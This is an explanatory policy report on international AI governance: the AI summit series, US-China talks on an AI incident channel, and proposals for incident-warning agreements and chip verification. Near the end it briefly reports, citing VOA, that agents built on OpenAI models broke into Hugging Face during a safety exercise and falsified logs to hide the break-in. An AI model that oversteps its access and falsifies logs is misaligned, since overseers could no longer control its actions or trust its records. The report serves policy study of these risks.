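The Paris summit produced the most initiatives, but many were vague. The signatories of its declaration agreed to launch a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. They also promised more work on AI's environmental impact. CSIS found few concrete actions in these pledges, and reported that some European officials were considering asking for an end to the summits. But one initiative, a foundation for public-interest projects called Current AI, started with $400 million in commitments from governments, philanthropies and companies.

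Much larger sums in Paris came from investors. France announced €109 billion of investment in AI, and the European Commission said it would add €50 billion to a private pledge of €150 billion. India used its summit to publicise more than $250 billion of infrastructure investment. Companies plan data centres over several years and for commercial reasons, so the summits probably affected the timing of the announcements more than the amounts.

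China also used the Paris summit to launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, its answer to calls for a Chinese safety institute. The association is not in the network, and CSIS notes that it works somewhat differently from the British and American institutes.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

India joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on technology supply chains, during the New Delhi AI summit. The State Department had launched the initiative separately from the AI summit series two months earlier in Washington, with its own summit and declaration. The New Delhi summit gave the two governments a large audience for the signing.

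Ten more partners joined Pax Silica at its second summit, in June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a looser statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Several experts at the closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised questioned what Pax Silica offers its members, because it has no public road map. Many members wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models, after the US government had delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

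China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization outside the AI summit series, at the 2025 World AI Conference, which China holds every year in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. At the New Delhi summit, the head of the Chinese delegation mentioned the Shanghai conference in his speech but not the new organisation. The same experts noted that the 29 countries that signed the founding agreement in July 2026 included no Western and few African ones, and thought the event was more about appearances than clear commitments. China presents the organisation as a way to help other countries build their own AI capabilities. The experts thought China had so far helped them more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

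The main arrangements therefore differ in what they owe to the AI summits:

| Arrangement | Origin | Role of the AI summit series | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley, 2023 | Commissioned it | Two editions and two updates |
| US–UK institute agreement | Washington, April 2024 | Led to it | Joint tests of two unreleased models |
| Network of institutes | Seoul, May 2024 | Created it | Three joint tests and a guide to best practice |
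| Seoul company commitments | Seoul, May 2024 | Created them and set the deadline | 12 of 20 companies published frameworks |
| Paris initiatives | Paris, February 2025 | Created some; provided a stage for investment | Few concrete actions at launch |
| New Delhi company commitments | New Delhi, February 2026 | Created them | Too early to judge |
| Pax Silica | Washington, December 2025 | Provided a stage for India's entry | 24 signatories |
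| World AI Cooperation Organization | Shanghai, July 2025 | None | 29 signatories to the founding agreement |

### Continuity or rival camps?

Supporters of side arrangements can argue, with some justification, that these have lasted while the declarations came to focus less on safety. The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration but stayed in the network, and the scientific report has kept the same subject under hosts who preferred to discuss investment. These arrangements had people to continue the work when the summit moved to another country. The institutes are permanent government bodies with their own budgets, so a new host's priorities affect them less. The Nuclear Security Summits left behind a contact group without that kind of support, and it soon became inactive.

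But the arrangements that lasted have changed much as the declarations did. The network dropped the word "safety" and now concentrates on the science of measurement, and the companies' second set of promises was weaker than their first. Looking only at the arrangements that people still discuss can also make the record seem better than it is.

Some of the safety work moved from the official programme to side events. CSIS counted about 100 side events around the Paris summit, several of them about loss of human control over AI. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, observe that outside events such as AI Safety Connect have become more established meeting places for researchers and campaigners whom the main agenda leaves out. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that summits help with informal coordination even without a treaty. That is plausible,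 but such events keep discussion going without committing governments to anything.

The opposing view is that side arrangements divide governments into an American camp and a Chinese one. Several of the experts in July worried that Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. The membership lists give this view some support. A country that depends on one side's chips or models may find it harder to join the other side's projects, even if no rule forbids it.

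The AI summits did little to cause this rivalry, however. Neither bloc's project came out of the summits, and the United States had begun restricting exports of advanced chips to China a year before the Bletchley summit. India could have joined Pax Silica in Washington without a summit in New Delhi. The rivalry produced the two groups, though they may now deepen it as each side recruits members and defends its promises.

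The network of institutes is a more debatable case, because it did come from the summits and has never included China. A small group of friendly governments could share code and agree on methods more easily than a group that included a rival. But the network's guidance will be less useful if Chinese developers follow different methods, since many companies outside China use Chinese models. The Seoul commitments did include Chinese companies, but none of them published a framework. The International AI Safety Report began at a meeting that included both the United States and China, but it contains no requests for either government to act.

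## How have the United States and China used summits to negotiate over AI?

American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the most capable AI models, so an understanding between their governments could matter more than a declaration by ninety countries. The two governments have negotiated over AI mainly when their presidents met. Some of those meetings took place around APEC summits and others during state visits, so comparing them provides a rough test of what a recurring summit contributes.

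| Date | Occasion | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Presidents' meeting around APEC, near San Francisco | Agreement to hold government talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials' meeting in Geneva | First formal talks |
| 16 November 2024 | Presidents' meeting around APEC, Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons decisions |
| 13–15 May 2026 | State visit to Beijing | Agreement to start a new dialogue |
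| 20 September 2026 | Trade talks in New York | First session of the new dialogue |
| 23–25 September 2026 | State visit to Washington | Agreement on an incident channel and a November session |
| 19 November 2026 | Presidents' meeting around APEC, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account |

### Talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at an estate south of San Francisco in November 2023, during that year's APEC summit. They agreed only that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI, although newspapers had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons. Officials held the talks in Geneva six months later. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* describes these as the two countries' first formal talks on AI and says they probably did not cover nuclear decisions. The two sides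 issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions.

In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round, according to the Chinese account in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. It did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025.

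Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima in November 2024. The White House said that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary made the same point. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. According to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never before stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had said so about their own weapons in 2022.

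The Lima promise was easy to make, since neither government was known to want AI to make nuclear launch decisions. It included no way to verify compliance and did not revive the two countries' stalled talks on nuclear arms. Still, Beijing had long resisted discussing its nuclear weapons with Washington at all, and it had now made a commitment about them on the record.

APEC probably mattered here because Biden and Xi were both going to Lima anyway. Biden had two months left in office and would hardly have flown to Beijing for one sentence about nuclear weapons.

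Donald Trump and Xi also met in Busan in October 2025, around the time of the next APEC summit, but the understanding they reached was about trade, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

### Two state visits in 2026

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). AI had become more urgent that spring after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. China was not among those given early access to the model. Deccan Herald's *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push* reports that White House officials now considered a "channel of communication" with China essential. China had suggested a formal dialogue led by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and a Chinese vice finance minister.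 Expectations were low, partly because neither ministry specialises in AI.

The two sides described the result differently. Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", by which he meant criminals and terrorists, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", as quoted in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. He added that the two countries should promote AI's development as well as its governance. This version was broad enough to include China's own access to the technology.

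Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of trade negotiations, held the new dialogue's first meeting on 20 September, four days before the presidents' next meeting. They discussed AI, tariffs and critical minerals for several hours at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. According to UDN's *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the AI discussion had not touched on American export controls, the policy China most wants to change.

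China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That is strictly accurate, because the Geneva talks took place outside that mechanism. It also suggests that the two governments were starting over rather than continuing the work begun under Biden.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed, and each government then published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI:

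| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

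"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, though researchers usually reserve the term for future systems far more capable than people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text did not. Otherwise the passages match almost phrase for phrase, so officials presumably negotiated the wording. The two governments did not issue it as a joint statement, though they had done so with their main climate announcements.

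The agreement barely defined the incident channel. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each government would tell the other.

The presidents seemed to want different things. Before the visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi said that the development of AI should be "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). These positions are compatible only because Xi's phrase is too vague to require anything new.

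### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Officials had hoped for more from the APEC summit in Shenzhen. In October the two governments were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome of the presidents' meeting there, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways to test advanced models before release and keep "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying it should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A few days later, Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reported that the details of the incident channel would be worked out at APEC.

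The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had urged the two countries to guard against AI's security risks together and keep the technology "under human control". The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts.

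Even Bessent's version contains two different rules. Requiring human involvement in "any" military decision would seem to forbid a defence system from shooting down an incoming missile by itself, while a ban on autonomy in "major" actions might allow it. Bessent also said in the same interview that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". One officer could satisfy that by approving an operation at the start and leaving AI to choose every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question and notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

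No joint text on the point seems to exist. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says the agreement Bessent described was not in any written statement released after the talks. The presidents could agree on a text that day, since they issued a joint statement with Vladimir Putin, but AI is not among the subjects listed in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), which are UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts.

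Xi may have agreed privately to a rule he did not want to put in writing, or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as a specific commitment. Either way, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement but much weaker, because in Lima both governments published the same commitment.

There are also reasons to doubt that either military wants a strict rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. In September, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

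The two governments also describe safeguards differently. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He had also told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". The Chinese account in Xinhua called for cooperation against risks but did not mention joint rules. The two governments may also mean different things by regulation. Earlier that month Trump had told CBS that China "has no guardrails", but The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) describes strict Chinese laws on AI content and data, and American opposition to new rules.

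### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

The November session may not have taken place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on 21 November that both sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th and were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism, but by 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that it took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, which could count as the promised "exchange" on a generous reading of the White House text, but two days later UDN still listed the dialogue as a separate meeting.

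Officials publicly confirmed that other groups met in November. The Board of Trade, which the presidents had agreed in May to create, held its first meeting by video on the 13th. Its farm group met in Beijing on the 23rd and 24th, and China's commerce ministry announced this the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The silence about the AI session therefore suggests a delay but doesn't prove one. China's defence ministry spokesman described a meeting on military crisis communications ten days after it ended, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and only eight days had passed since the planned AI session.

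No public record shows that the incident channel has operated. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification system, which is weaker than September's promise to "establish" one. It also reported that the system's scope and operation were still unclear. Neither government seems to have said who would send or receive a warning. The governments would also need to learn of incidents themselves, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, argues that both would first have to make their own companies report serious ones.

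The United States and China already have a hotline between their militaries, but American officials have complained that China often does not pick up.

It is too early to call the AI channel a failure. It was only ten weeks old in early December, and the Board of Trade took six months to hold its first meeting even though both presidents wanted results on trade. The two sides had also not finished a memorandum on preventing military accidents, which they had agreed in September to sign. The Korea Times reports that progress had been slow because of disagreements within the American administration.

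### What APEC and the G20 contributed

Bessent and He prepared the incident channel at trade talks in New York, and the two governments announced it after a state visit, so it did not need a multilateral summit. Trump and Xi did not depend on APEC for a chance to meet, because they were willing to make special trips to each other's capitals.

Under Biden, the situation was almost the reverse. He never visited China as president, and Xi visited the United States only once in those years, for the San Francisco summit. Special trips were politically difficult then, and both of the presidents' AI agreements came from meetings around APEC. Two meetings are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that summits help rivals most when a special trip would be hard to defend at home.

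In 2026 the APEC and G20 summits served mainly as occasions for follow-up meetings. When Xi left Washington, the two sides had agreed that the presidents would meet at APEC in Shenzhen in November and then at the G20 summit near Miami, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Each government could therefore expect the other to ask about September's promises within eight weeks.

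The date of the Shenzhen summit had little visible effect on the AI talks. Officials held September's session just before a presidential meeting, so they had to have something ready. If UDN's date is right, they planned November's session for eight days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, which would have removed most of the pressure to settle the channel's details before the summit. The presidents could still have given officials new instructions in Shenzhen, but neither government has published any.

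The two governments also remained far from a wider agreement. On 16 November, three days before the summit, Washington tightened its chip restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The presidents met anyway, and the Chinese account of their meeting did not mention the chips. That suggests both sides can keep AI safety separate from the technology contest, but it also means they are not exchanging concessions on one for concessions on the other. China has little to gain from accepting American proposals on safety if its access to chips is not part of the negotiations.

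Trump has repeatedly refused to slow American AI development, arguing that this could help China get ahead. At the APEC summit, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Opposing "globalist regulation" leaves room for an agreement with China alone, and a government that distrusts global rules may prefer bilateral ones. But opposing "anything to control or stifle" AI would also rule out any bilateral limit that had force. An incident channel is easier for him to accept because it would not slow development.

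Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve. He believes China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up, which makes both sides wary of cooperating. He still considers talks useful for helping each government understand the risks and for building some confidence. The outcome in Shenzhen supports his caution more than his hopes for talks, since the presidents produced a new principle but no agreed text.

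The AI dialogue also depends on trade relations, because the same officials run both sets of talks under the same mechanism. That gives them frequent chances to meet, but a breakdown over tariffs could also stop the AI talks. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in a year at the G20 summit in December, weeks before the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

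## How could side agreements be used next in AI governance?

AI governance has some of the same problems as climate diplomacy. Governments can free-ride on other countries' spending on safety, and a summit host can fill a list of signatories with governments that promise nothing new. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) also points out that governments at the first COP in 1995 pressed for binding commitments years before scientists had reached a strong consensus on the causes of warming, and that experts now disagree at least as much about the dangers of AI.

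### Where the climate comparison fails

The largest difference is in how few countries matter. The UN's scientific panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), gives these figures for 2025:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable new AI models | 59 (55%) | 35 (33%) | 13 (12%) |

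Two governments therefore have jurisdiction over 90% of this computing power, whereas it takes about a dozen emitters to account for three-quarters of greenhouse gases. Voluntary coalitions tend to stay small, which matters less if two members can cover most of the problem. But this concentration also means that no coalition can make up for the absence of either government. The computing figures are a rough guide to influence, because they omit unknown clusters and show where the chips are, not who uses them. A few other places have influence through the supply chain. For example, the Dutch company ASML and Taiwan's TSMC each have at least 80% of the world market for one step in making advanced chips.

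Companies also know more about their AI models than governments do. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from fuel sales and satellite images. But private developers built 91% of the notable AI models, and the UN panel reports that government experts mainly see the test data those developers choose to share. When a minister makes a promise about frontier AI, often only a company can deliver it or check that it was kept.

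AI companies have good reason to keep much of this information secret. Details of how a company trains or guards a model could help a rival or a thief, whereas a country loses little by publishing how much coal it burns.

AI also changes a lot between summits. The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. At that rate, the length would grow roughly 5 to 16 times in the 16 months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits. A promise to close a coal plant stays relevant because the plant lasts for decades, but an AI agreement that lists particular models or abilities could be out of date by the next summit. It would do better to set out a procedure that officials can keep updating.

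### Five subjects for an agreement

These differences affect which form of agreement suits each subject:

| Subject | Who must take part | What each side would reveal | How others could check | Best form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Governments whose companies run frontier models, and likely victims | That an incident happened and how to defend against it | Drills, and comparison with incidents that become public | Bilateral deal between rivals; small coalition among friendly governments |
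| Shared test methods | AI institutes, with developers' help | Procedures and scores, but not the most dangerous questions | Repeating each other's tests | Technical working group |
| Protection of model weights | Frontier developers and their governments | The level of protection, but not how it works | Audits and simulated attacks by each country's own experts | Coalition pledge that includes companies |
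| Trials of verification | A few governments, data-centre operators and chip makers | Limited facts about chips and their use | Independent experts trying to cheat the system | Technical working group |
| Limits on the pace of development | The United States and China at least | The size of training runs and the location of chips | Chip tracking and inspections | Bilateral deal, then a binding treaty |

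Agreements to warn other countries about AI incidents are probably the easiest place to start, because a government can send a warning without slowing its own companies. IAPS's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* calls a light but formal notification system between the two countries a relatively achievable goal. The two governments have already agreed in principle to a channel, and Tanner and colleagues report that incident sharing was also a subject of the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026.

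Test methods are a good subject for a working group, as the institutes' network has shown. Brookings recommends limiting US-China talks to this kind of technical exchange as well, with technical experts in both delegations and no bargaining over export controls. Even between friendly countries, it is safer for institutes to share their procedures and keep some test questions private. A model can memorise the answers if questions leak into its training data, and a good set of questions about biological weapons is itself sensitive.

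A common test would still not certify that a model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that results are hard to interpret. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably of little use to someone planning an attack, but one that can answer them may still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Governments would therefore need to agree on what a score means as well as how to measure it.

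A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments use the AI summits to agree on security standards. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of protection. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached it. Companies could pledge to reach a given level by a given date. Each government could then have its own experts attack the defences, and publish only whether the company passed.

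Such a pledge makes more sense among allies than between the United States and China, which suspect each other of stealing technology. It would also leave two large gaps. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so there is nothing to steal, and a rival can partly copy a closed model by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this, and China rejected the accusation as groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

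### Checking a promise without exposing secrets

Verification means showing another party that you are keeping to agreed rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that does this while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make this possible, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) finds that the research needs to advance significantly before states could confidently verify rules on large-scale AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also finds that many of the best technical methods are not yet feasible, but suggests that physical inspections could often take their place.

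One method checks where a chip is. A server sends it a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures the time *t* until the reply arrives. Since no signal travels faster than light, whose speed is *c*, the chip's distance *d* from the server cannot exceed half the distance that light covers in that time:

*d* ≤ *ct*/2

If a chip's reply to a signal arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. This could help show that a chip has not left a permitted country, but not what it is computing.

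Inspectors could look for tampering by opening randomly chosen racks of chips. If a share *p* of the racks in a large data centre are altered, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 5% of the racks altered, 20 checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and 60 checks have a 95% chance. Inspectors therefore need to see only a small part of the building, which should make companies more willing to accept inspections. The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise tampering and know about every data centre.

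A few friendly governments could try both methods at a volunteer's data centre. They would set a date for reporting the results and pay a second team to try to cheat. They would then learn whether the methods work before any treaty depended on them.

Limits on the pace of AI development would depend on all of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in training and ban some research. Members would track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. In the July 2026 version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. China has objected to measures that would keep it from catching up, and the United States does not want to lose its lead.

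A cap on computation would also need frequent revision. Suppose better algorithms make training six times as efficient each year. After 16 months, a developer could use about 9 × 10²³ operations to match a model that once took 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues cite one treaty proposal in which members would review the limit at least yearly. They also cite researchers who would revise such limits as often as every couple of months. A summit could approve the rule for revising the cap, but a standing technical body would have to apply it.

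### An illustration: a warning agreement for Geneva

The agreement below is an illustration, not an existing proposal. Its five founding members all belong to the network of AI institutes and would launch it at the Geneva summit in June 2027.

| Term | Illustrative provision |
|---|---|
| Members | Australia, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the United States |
| Legal form | A non-binding memorandum that expires after three years unless members renew it |
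| Urgent trigger | Theft of a frontier model's weights; a developer's loss of control over a system; help from a model towards a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; or severe harm that is crossing borders |
| Slower trigger | A near miss that reveals a flaw other countries' systems may share |
| Deadline | A first warning within 24 hours of the government learning of an urgent case, and a fuller account within 72; near misses within 14 days |
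| Contact points | Technical staff on duty day and night in each country, and a named senior official to call if they do not answer within an hour |
| Protected information | Warnings leave out weights, working attack code and personal data; recipients may use them only for defence and may not publish them without permission |
| Drills | Two a year, one of them unannounced |
| Report | To the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates, with the number of warnings, the delays and the drill results |
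| New members | Any government with a domestic reporting law and a staffed contact point that passes a drill; four-fifths of members must approve |

The first three urgent triggers follow *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that governments respond to them before anyone has proved harm. The proposal is based on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. A developer may notice that someone has stolen its model weights but never learn what the thief does with them. California's law on frontier AI, by contrast, counts a theft of weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

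Members would have to write these definitions themselves, because existing ones conflict. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that a widely used incident database includes cases in which AI "very nearly caused" harm, while the EU's definition of a serious incident requires an actual result such as a death or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Suppose a developer in London discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that someone has copied the weights of its newest model. It tells the British duty officer at 9 p.m. The UK then has until 9 p.m. on Tuesday to warn the other four members. The warning would say what kind of model it was, what a thief could do with it and what signs to look for, but it would not describe the hole in the company's defences. If the theft took place ten days before the company noticed, the others could hear about it eleven and a half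 days late without anyone missing a deadline. The total delay is

*time to discover* + *time to tell the government* + *time to warn the others*

and the memorandum controls only the last part.

The drills would test the channel when nothing has gone wrong. Five members have 5 × 4 = 20 one-way connections, and one drill could check them all. Drill results would also help readers interpret the report to the next summit. A year without warnings could mean that nothing happened or that members didn't report what did happen, and the second is more likely if members also failed their drills.

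The Geneva summit would give officials a deadline and ministers something to announce. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), Switzerland plans a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva". Officials could use these to settle the text and hold a first drill in the spring, so that ministers would sign an arrangement that already worked. The question is narrow and the institutes have technical staff, and both conditions helped the working group on HFCs.

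China is not a founding member because it nominally already has a separate channel with the United States, and because requiring its agreement could delay the start. Washington and Beijing could use similar terms in their own deal, though they would probably share less in each warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by VOA, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

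### How the agreement could fail

The most likely failure is that governments would have no incident reports to share. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that rules on reporting serious incidents were missing more often than any other kind. Of 105 entries on such rules, 78 recorded that none existed. Australia and the UK, both founding members in the illustration, each had more than 40 provisions across the areas studied, but only two on reporting incidents. The five governments would need to pass reporting rules soon after Geneva or rely on companies to report voluntarily.

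The agreement could also fail if the United States left. The other four could still warn one another about attacks on their own networks, but most of the leading developers would be outside the agreement. A government might also keep quiet to protect a national champion, or because its own armed forces or spies were involved, and the others may never find out.

Too many warnings would be as bad as too few. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, about one a day. If members passed on all of them, duty officers would soon stop reading carefully. The paper also cautions that someone could deliberately cause incidents to keep restrictions on AI in place, so a count of warnings would be a poor basis for deciding when to relax those restrictions.

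Some serious harms would never meet the triggers. Gomez and colleagues tried their eight criteria on ten cases. Five qualified for the highest level, two for a lower alert, and three for neither, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Gomez and colleagues also judged that such criteria work poorly for harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. There is no starting date from which to count 24 hours, so governments would do better to monitor the rate and respond when it rises abnormally.

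AI systems can also hide an incident. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to conceal the break-in. Even an honest developer may report an incident late if it cannot trust its own records.

### Giving the summits a memory

An agreement like this would need someone to update the contact list, run the drills and write the report when the summit moves to a new host. Velasco and colleagues proposed a structure in 2025 that could provide this. It has two tracks, one for the governments most involved in advanced AI to discuss its risks with the leading companies, and one for a wider group to discuss how AI could serve the public. The first group would choose hosts two years ahead from countries that bid, rotating between regions where possible. Officials and ministers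 would also meet between summits to check on earlier promises, supported by a small permanent secretariat.

In their 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues again argued for two tracks, technical meetings and a more durable secretariat. The longer gap between summits strengthens their argument for interim meetings. At the rate the UN panel cites, the length of tasks that AI can do would grow two- to threefold in six months, which is easier for officials to keep up with than the 5- to 16-fold growth expected between summits.

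The two-track idea is harder to defend to the countries outside the core group. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. These countries may also have different priorities. In the consultations for the UN dialogue, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other participants put safety first. Many governments could see a small track on safety as an exclusive group pursuing other people's priorities, and a second track with no influence over the first would not change that impression. Publishing the first group's drafts and letting others comment before a summit would help a little.

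Some follow-up does not need governments. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit Partnership on AI promises to track progress on past and future summit commitments. It can check whether a company has published a document, but governments would be very unlikely to let it watch a confidential drill.

Belfield would use the summits to build gradually towards an international agency like the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites:

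1. National institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes share data and develop common methods.
3. Governments use the summits to agree on safeguards, such as security levels for model weights.
4. Governments and outside experts monitor whether companies comply, at first by comparing published promises with independent findings and later by checking chips remotely.
5. Auditors try out inspections of the largest data centres.

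Institutes have made progress on the first two steps, but the summits have made little on the third. Governments said in Seoul that they hoped to develop proposals on thresholds of severe risk before the Paris summit. The New Delhi declaration left out frontier AI. A few governments could still take the later steps through a side agreement, starting with a trial inspection.

The nuclear precedent also shows how long this can take. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but governments agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s. Belfield's plan depends on computing power remaining the main source of AI progress, so that development stays concentrated in a few huge data centres that are easy to find and inspect. Better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the plan. Belfield also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, but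 such an agency could not reassure its members about China, the other leading developer.

### Would voluntary deals delay law?

Perlo thinks governments should already be negotiating binding rules on AI. Reaching the Paris Agreement took 21 COPs, and its emissions targets are not binding. Governments may not have that much time with AI. Perlo wants them to start serious talks on enforceable limits at the next summit and to draft texts they could adopt if a severe danger becomes concrete.

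The objection to side agreements is that they give governments an excuse to avoid legislating. A minister can point to a pledge instead of proposing a law, and companies can tell legislators they are already dealing with the problem. The American approach fits this worry. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing. However, an administration that opposes binding rules would probably have rejected them even without a voluntary scheme. The EU has postponed its existing law's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months, but no summit pledge appears to have caused the delay.

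There is also some evidence that voluntary commitments lead to law. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul later became part of legal reporting requirements, and Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on earlier summit commitments. Binding agreements are not guaranteed to be fast or effective either. Perlo's own example is the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified, partly because China had no obligation to cut its emissions.

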